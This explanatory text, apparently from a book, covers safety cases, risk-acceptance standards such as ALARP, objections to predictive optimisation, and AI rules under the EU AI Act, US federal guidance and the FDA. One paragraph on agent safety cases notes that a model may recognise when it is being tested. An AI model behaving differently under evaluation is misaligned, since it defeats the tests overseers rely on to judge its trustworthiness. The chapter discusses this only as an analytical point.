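A safety case begins with a claim that could turn out to be false. For a hospital's sepsis alert, the claim might be that patients with sepsis on the adult wards will be at least as safe with the alert as without it, provided that a nurse responds to each alarm within 15 minutes. "The alert is safe" would be too vague. The writer then breaks the claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and lists the objections that would defeat the main claim, which engineers call *defeaters*.

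| What must be true | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The alert gets treatment to some patients sooner | Silent trial on the hospital's own patients | Doctors already suspected sepsis in nearly every case it caught |
| Nurses respond within 15 minutes | Response times from a pilot | The pilot wards had extra staff |
| Patients whose sepsis it misses are treated as quickly as before | Time to antibiotics for missed cases, before and after | Nurses have come to treat silence as good news |
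| The ward copes when the alert is down | A night's drill without it | The drill took place on a quiet night |
| Staff notice if the alert gets worse | Monthly checks against diagnoses | The supplier updates the model between checks |

The main claim depends on all five supporting claims being true. If a reviewer is 95 percent sure of each, and the claims are independent, the reviewer should be only 77 percent sure of the whole case ($0.95^5$). A case that depends on many fairly convincing claims can therefore be weak.

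The claim about missed patients is the weakest part of this argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 patients develop sepsis and the alert catches 600 and misses 400. If doctors had already suspected sepsis in 450 of the 600, the alert leads to earlier treatment for only 150. If the absence of an alert reassures staff and delays treatment for 150 of the 400 missed patients, and a delay does as much harm as earlier treatment does good, the alert has no net benefit, even though it still catches 60 percent of cases as promised.

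A silent trial can't test this claim, because staff don't see the alert and so can't be reassured by it. The hospital can test it only by using the alert. It could reasonably start with a few wards and compare how quickly patients the alert misses get antibiotics there and elsewhere. Before starting, it could agree on how long a delay would lead it to switch the alert off.

Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had left about 40 percent of the listed hazards open. People who want a project to go ahead tend to collect evidence that it should. The best remedy is probably to assign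 someone outside the project to try to refute the case, and to give them enough time and access to the data.

A general-purpose AI agent has no single stated use, so its safety case needs a different kind of argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The inability argument was the easiest to support with tests, but it fails once a model becomes capable enough, as the attack on Hugging Face showed for hacking. The trustworthiness argument depends on how the model behaves in tests, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

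### How safe is safe enough?

Even a sound safety case needs a standard for "safe enough". The most intuitive standard is that the new system must do better than the present process. This comparison is fair, and it stops people from demanding perfection from a machine while tolerating a bad human routine. But if the present process is terrible, a system can meet this standard and still be bad.

The second standard, common in British safety law, requires an organisation to reduce risk *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). A court explained the idea in a 1949 case about the collapse of an unsupported roadway in a coal mine. An employer must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. An organisation must therefore keep improving a system that is already better than the old one, until any further precaution would be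 grossly disproportionate. The drawback is that the organisation that pays for a precaution often also estimates its cost.

The third standard limits the risk that any one person may bear, however much others benefit. For industrial hazards, Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests a limit of about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. Such a limit protects people who face a high risk even when the average risk is low, but someone has to choose the number, and a strict limit can rule out a system that would have saved lives.

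The three can conflict. Suppose a benefits agency decides 9,000 claims a year from group A and 1,000 from group B, and its caseworkers get 8 percent wrong in each group. A new system gets 4 percent wrong in group A and 12 percent in group B. The agency could also have a second person check every group B claim, which would halve that group's errors.

| Wrong decisions | Caseworkers | New system | New system with second check |
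|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 720 | 360 | 360 |
| Group B | 80 | 120 | 60 |
| Total | 800 | 480 | 420 |

The new system passes the first standard, with 40 percent fewer errors. It fails the second, which limits the error rate for any group to 10 percent. Whether it passes ALARP depends on the price of the second check. At $20 a claim, the agency would pay $20,000 to prevent 60 errors, or about $333 per error. If a wrong decision does $1,000 of harm, ALARP requires the check, and with it the system meets all three standards.

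Now suppose that checking these claims requires specialists who cost $600 a claim. Preventing one error would then cost $10,000, ten times the harm it causes, so the agency could argue that it has done enough and leave group B at 12 percent. That would still violate the fixed limit. The agency could instead keep caseworkers for group B and use the system only for group A, which would result in 440 errors. But one group would then wait longer, and sorting claimants by nationality or ethnicity may be illegal.

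No formula can determine whether 360 fewer errors in one group justify 40 more in another. It seems wrong to impose the extra errors on people who are already worse off, and easier to defend them if the agency can find and correct them quickly. Britain's approach to industrial risk combines two of the standards. It sets a limit that almost nothing may exceed, and requires risks below that limit to be kept as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The same approach suits AI, with a further comparison against the present process to check that the change is worth making.

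### Predictions that perhaps nobody should use

Some researchers think a whole class of systems fails before these standards are even considered. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, 2023) examines software that uses machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, then uses those predictions to make decisions about them. Examples include predicting which defendants will reoffend or which applicants will do well in a job. The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight consequential uses as case studies, and found that the same set of objections applied to all eight.

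Five of these objections have come up already: the software predicts a proxy, conditions change, some groups get worse predictions, people can't contest the result, and people learn to game it. The other two are that good predictions do not always lead to good decisions, and that many life outcomes are hard to predict.

An accurate prediction can still lead to a bad decision. A well-known medical model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because hospitals gave those patients intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have removed the care that kept them alive. Similarly, a model may correctly predict that a defendant will miss a court date, even though a text reminder would have been enough to get him there.

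In a 2020 study by Salganik and colleagues, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes such as school grades for children in several thousand American families. Although the teams had thousands of facts about each family, the best entries were only slightly better than a simple model with four inputs. Today's AI could perhaps predict better from the same records, but no model can account for things nobody recorded, such as an illness or a helpful teacher.

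Wang and colleagues conclude that redesign does not easily fix these flaws, and that developers should have to show that such a system isn't harmful. This requires more than testing for bias, because a developer who equalised the error rates would still need to answer the other objections.

Refusing to use a model also harms people, who are often harder to identify than those harmed by using one. Judges already predict what defendants will do, and do it badly. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) that an algorithm could cut the number of people New York City jailed before trial by about 42 percent with no increase in crime. If that is right, many people sat in jail because judges guessed wrong. But the estimate comes from a simulation in which the algorithm made the decisions. Megan Stevenson found that when Kentucky made judges consult a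 risk score, releases rose only slightly, and the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits.

The objection is strongest when a prediction leads to punishment and the authority could instead respond to what someone has done. It is weaker when help is scarce, such as 500 places in a treatment programme for 5,000 patients, because somebody has to choose and a lottery or a queue also leaves people out. The sepsis alert also fits the definition of predictive optimisation, but a doctor can examine the patient and will know within days whether the prediction was right. When Amsterdam stopped its fraud model, applicants were left to caseworkers with biases of their own, so the case for refusing a system should include a plan for what happens instead.

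### What the EU AI Act asks for

Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It also bans most software that infers employees' or pupils' emotions. For other consequential uses it creates a *high-risk* category with duties for *providers*, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and *deployers*, who use it. The category covers stand-alone systems, such as software for choosing job applicants, rating people's credit and deciding on welfare benefits, and AI in products that safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

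The provider must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. Under *Article 9*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, the process must cover both the intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". For the gun detector at Kenwood High School, that might include a principal acting on an alert that someone else has cancelled. The provider must also test the system before release against measures and thresholds set in advance, which makes it harder to loosen them after a disappointing result.

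Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not set a level. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes reading this phrase in light of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") and the principles of precaution and proportionality. That would help, but it does not fit the text perfectly. Article 9 tells providers to design out risks as far as "technically feasible", which on its face leaves no room for considering cost. It also limits risk management to risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. Read literally, this would let a provider leave out a risk that nobody can reduce, even though such a risk may be the best reason not to sell the system.

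Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system in a safe state. These conditions are sensible, but a provider can meet them with a good interface and a stop button. The evidence on human oversight suggests that the deployer's staffing and incentives matter just as much as the design.

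The rules on fallbacks are weaker. *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It allows providers to achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", but they could comply in some other way. Nothing in the article obliges a benefits office to keep enough caseworkers to take over when the software stops.

Deployers have their own duties under *Article 26*. They must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. Deployers of stand-alone systems must tell people when the system helps make a decision about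 them. Another article requires public bodies and some private firms, such as banks that rate people's credit, to assess before using a system whose rights it could harm and what they will do if that harm occurs.

The provider must report a serious incident to the national authorities, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 73*, providers of AI in medical devices, such as a hospital's alert, must report only breaches of fundamental rights under the Act, since device law has its own system for reporting deaths and injuries.

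### Most of these duties do not apply yet

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It took effect six days before the duties were due to start. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. If a Dutch city bought a new welfare-fraud model today, these rules would start to apply in about a year at the earliest, and a hospital installing a sepsis alert would have longer.

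Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the Act's bans and its duties for general-purpose models still apply, and that most transparency duties, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot, have applied since 2 August 2026. From 2 December 2026, the Act also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Organisations must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. National authorities received their enforcement powers in August, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that enforcement can begin in practice only where a country has set up its authority.

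The amendment did not postpone the article on incident reporting, but it did postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. It is therefore doubtful that a provider has to report anything under that article before December 2027.

The case for the delay is that the technical standards and many of the national authorities were late. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the standards are supposed to set out how providers can show that they have reached it. Without them, a small company would have had to guess what the law required, pay for tests on that basis, and perhaps pay again once the standards appeared. Banks, which use AI to decide who gets credit, welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

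One argument against the delay is that people will spend another 16 months subject to systems that the Act doesn't yet require anyone to check. Some of the postponed duties hardly depend on technical standards, so lawmakers could have let those start on time. For example, a bank can keep its logs and tell an applicant that software helped to reject her without waiting for a standard.

The delay also enlarges an exemption for older systems. The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. A company that releases a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the rules. It also has a reason not to improve the tool, since the rules would apply after a major redesign. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without a redesign, but systems for private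 employers have no such deadline.

Other critics object that the amendment changed too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the mostly cosmetic changes only postpone the problem. The delay in the standards justifies pausing the duties that rely on them, but it doesn't justify indefinitely exempting tools released during the pause.

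### American rules for government AI

The United States has no general equivalent of the Act, but in April 2025 the White House budget office set rules for federal agencies' own AI in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety (National Law Review). Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* lists the main duties as testing before use, a written impact assessment, continuous monitoring and a meaningful chance for people to intervene.

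These duties fall on the agency that uses the system, so they are closer to the conditions of use than much of the EU's law is. The impact assessment must cover both the expected benefit and the possible harm, and an official must accept the remaining risk. The memorandum also calls for a fail-safe where practicable and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document that they complied, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. They can grant themselves waivers, but must report and publish them.

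A sepsis alert in a federal veterans' hospital would almost certainly be high-impact. Winston & Strawn's *White House memorandum elaborates on prior executive order* says that the memorandum presumes AI is high-impact if it affects patients' diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment. A private hospital could install the same alert without meeting the memorandum's requirements for high-impact AI.

Whether a system counts as high-impact depends largely on the words "principal basis". In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). That makes sense if those hiring reach their own conclusions, but in the American hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants made every choice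 themselves and still largely copied the AI's bias. A tool can therefore be the principal basis for a decision even when an agency describes it as support.

Agencies have also struggled to carry out the rules. The inspector general of the Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, told the agency to classify high-impact AI uses better (FedScoop, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, 2026). *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) finds that the Department of Homeland Security has not met even the administration's minimal standards for disclosing its AI. At the Department of Agriculture, an IT official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts (Will, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, 2026). An agency in that position should use the AI for fewer tasks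 or find a safeguard that doesn't depend on the staff it has lost.

### A sector regulator: the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical software mainly through its manufacturer. The manufacturer states the intended use and must show either that the product is reasonably safe and effective or, more often, that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer can also get advance permission for specified future updates, so it does not have to apply again each time it retrains a model. After release, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and hospitals have reporting duties too.

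A 2016 law exempts certain tools that advise clinicians from these requirements if the clinicians can independently review the basis for the advice. In January 2026, the FDA loosened its guidance on which tools qualify. The exemption relies on doctors catching bad advice when they can see the reasons for it, but the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment often failed to catch it. Epic's first sepsis model came into wide use without FDA authorisation. The FDA first authorised an AI tool for sepsis, made by another company, in 2024.

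FDA authorisation doesn't establish whether the alert suits a hospital's own patients, which threshold the hospital should use, or whether it has enough nurses to respond.

| | Does it work? | How bad could a failure be? | What keeps the harm small? | Left to the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider tests against its own thresholds | Provider assesses foreseeable risks; some deployers assess effects on rights | Provider designs for oversight; deployer supplies overseers and reports risks | Whether to use it at all, and who does the work if it stops |
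| M-25-21 | Agency tests before use | Agency writes an impact assessment | Monitoring, human intervention, appeals | Whether a use is high-impact, and whether to waive a duty |
| FDA | Manufacturer shows equivalence, or safety and effectiveness | Manufacturer's risk class and evidence | Controls on design and updates, injury reports | Local testing, thresholds, staffing and outages |

Many of the American failures described so far fall outside both federal regimes. Baltimore County's gun detection system is neither federal nor a medical device, and Michigan's fraud software belonged to a state. People harmed by systems like these must rely on state law, general consumer and civil rights law, and whatever protections the buyer put in the contract.
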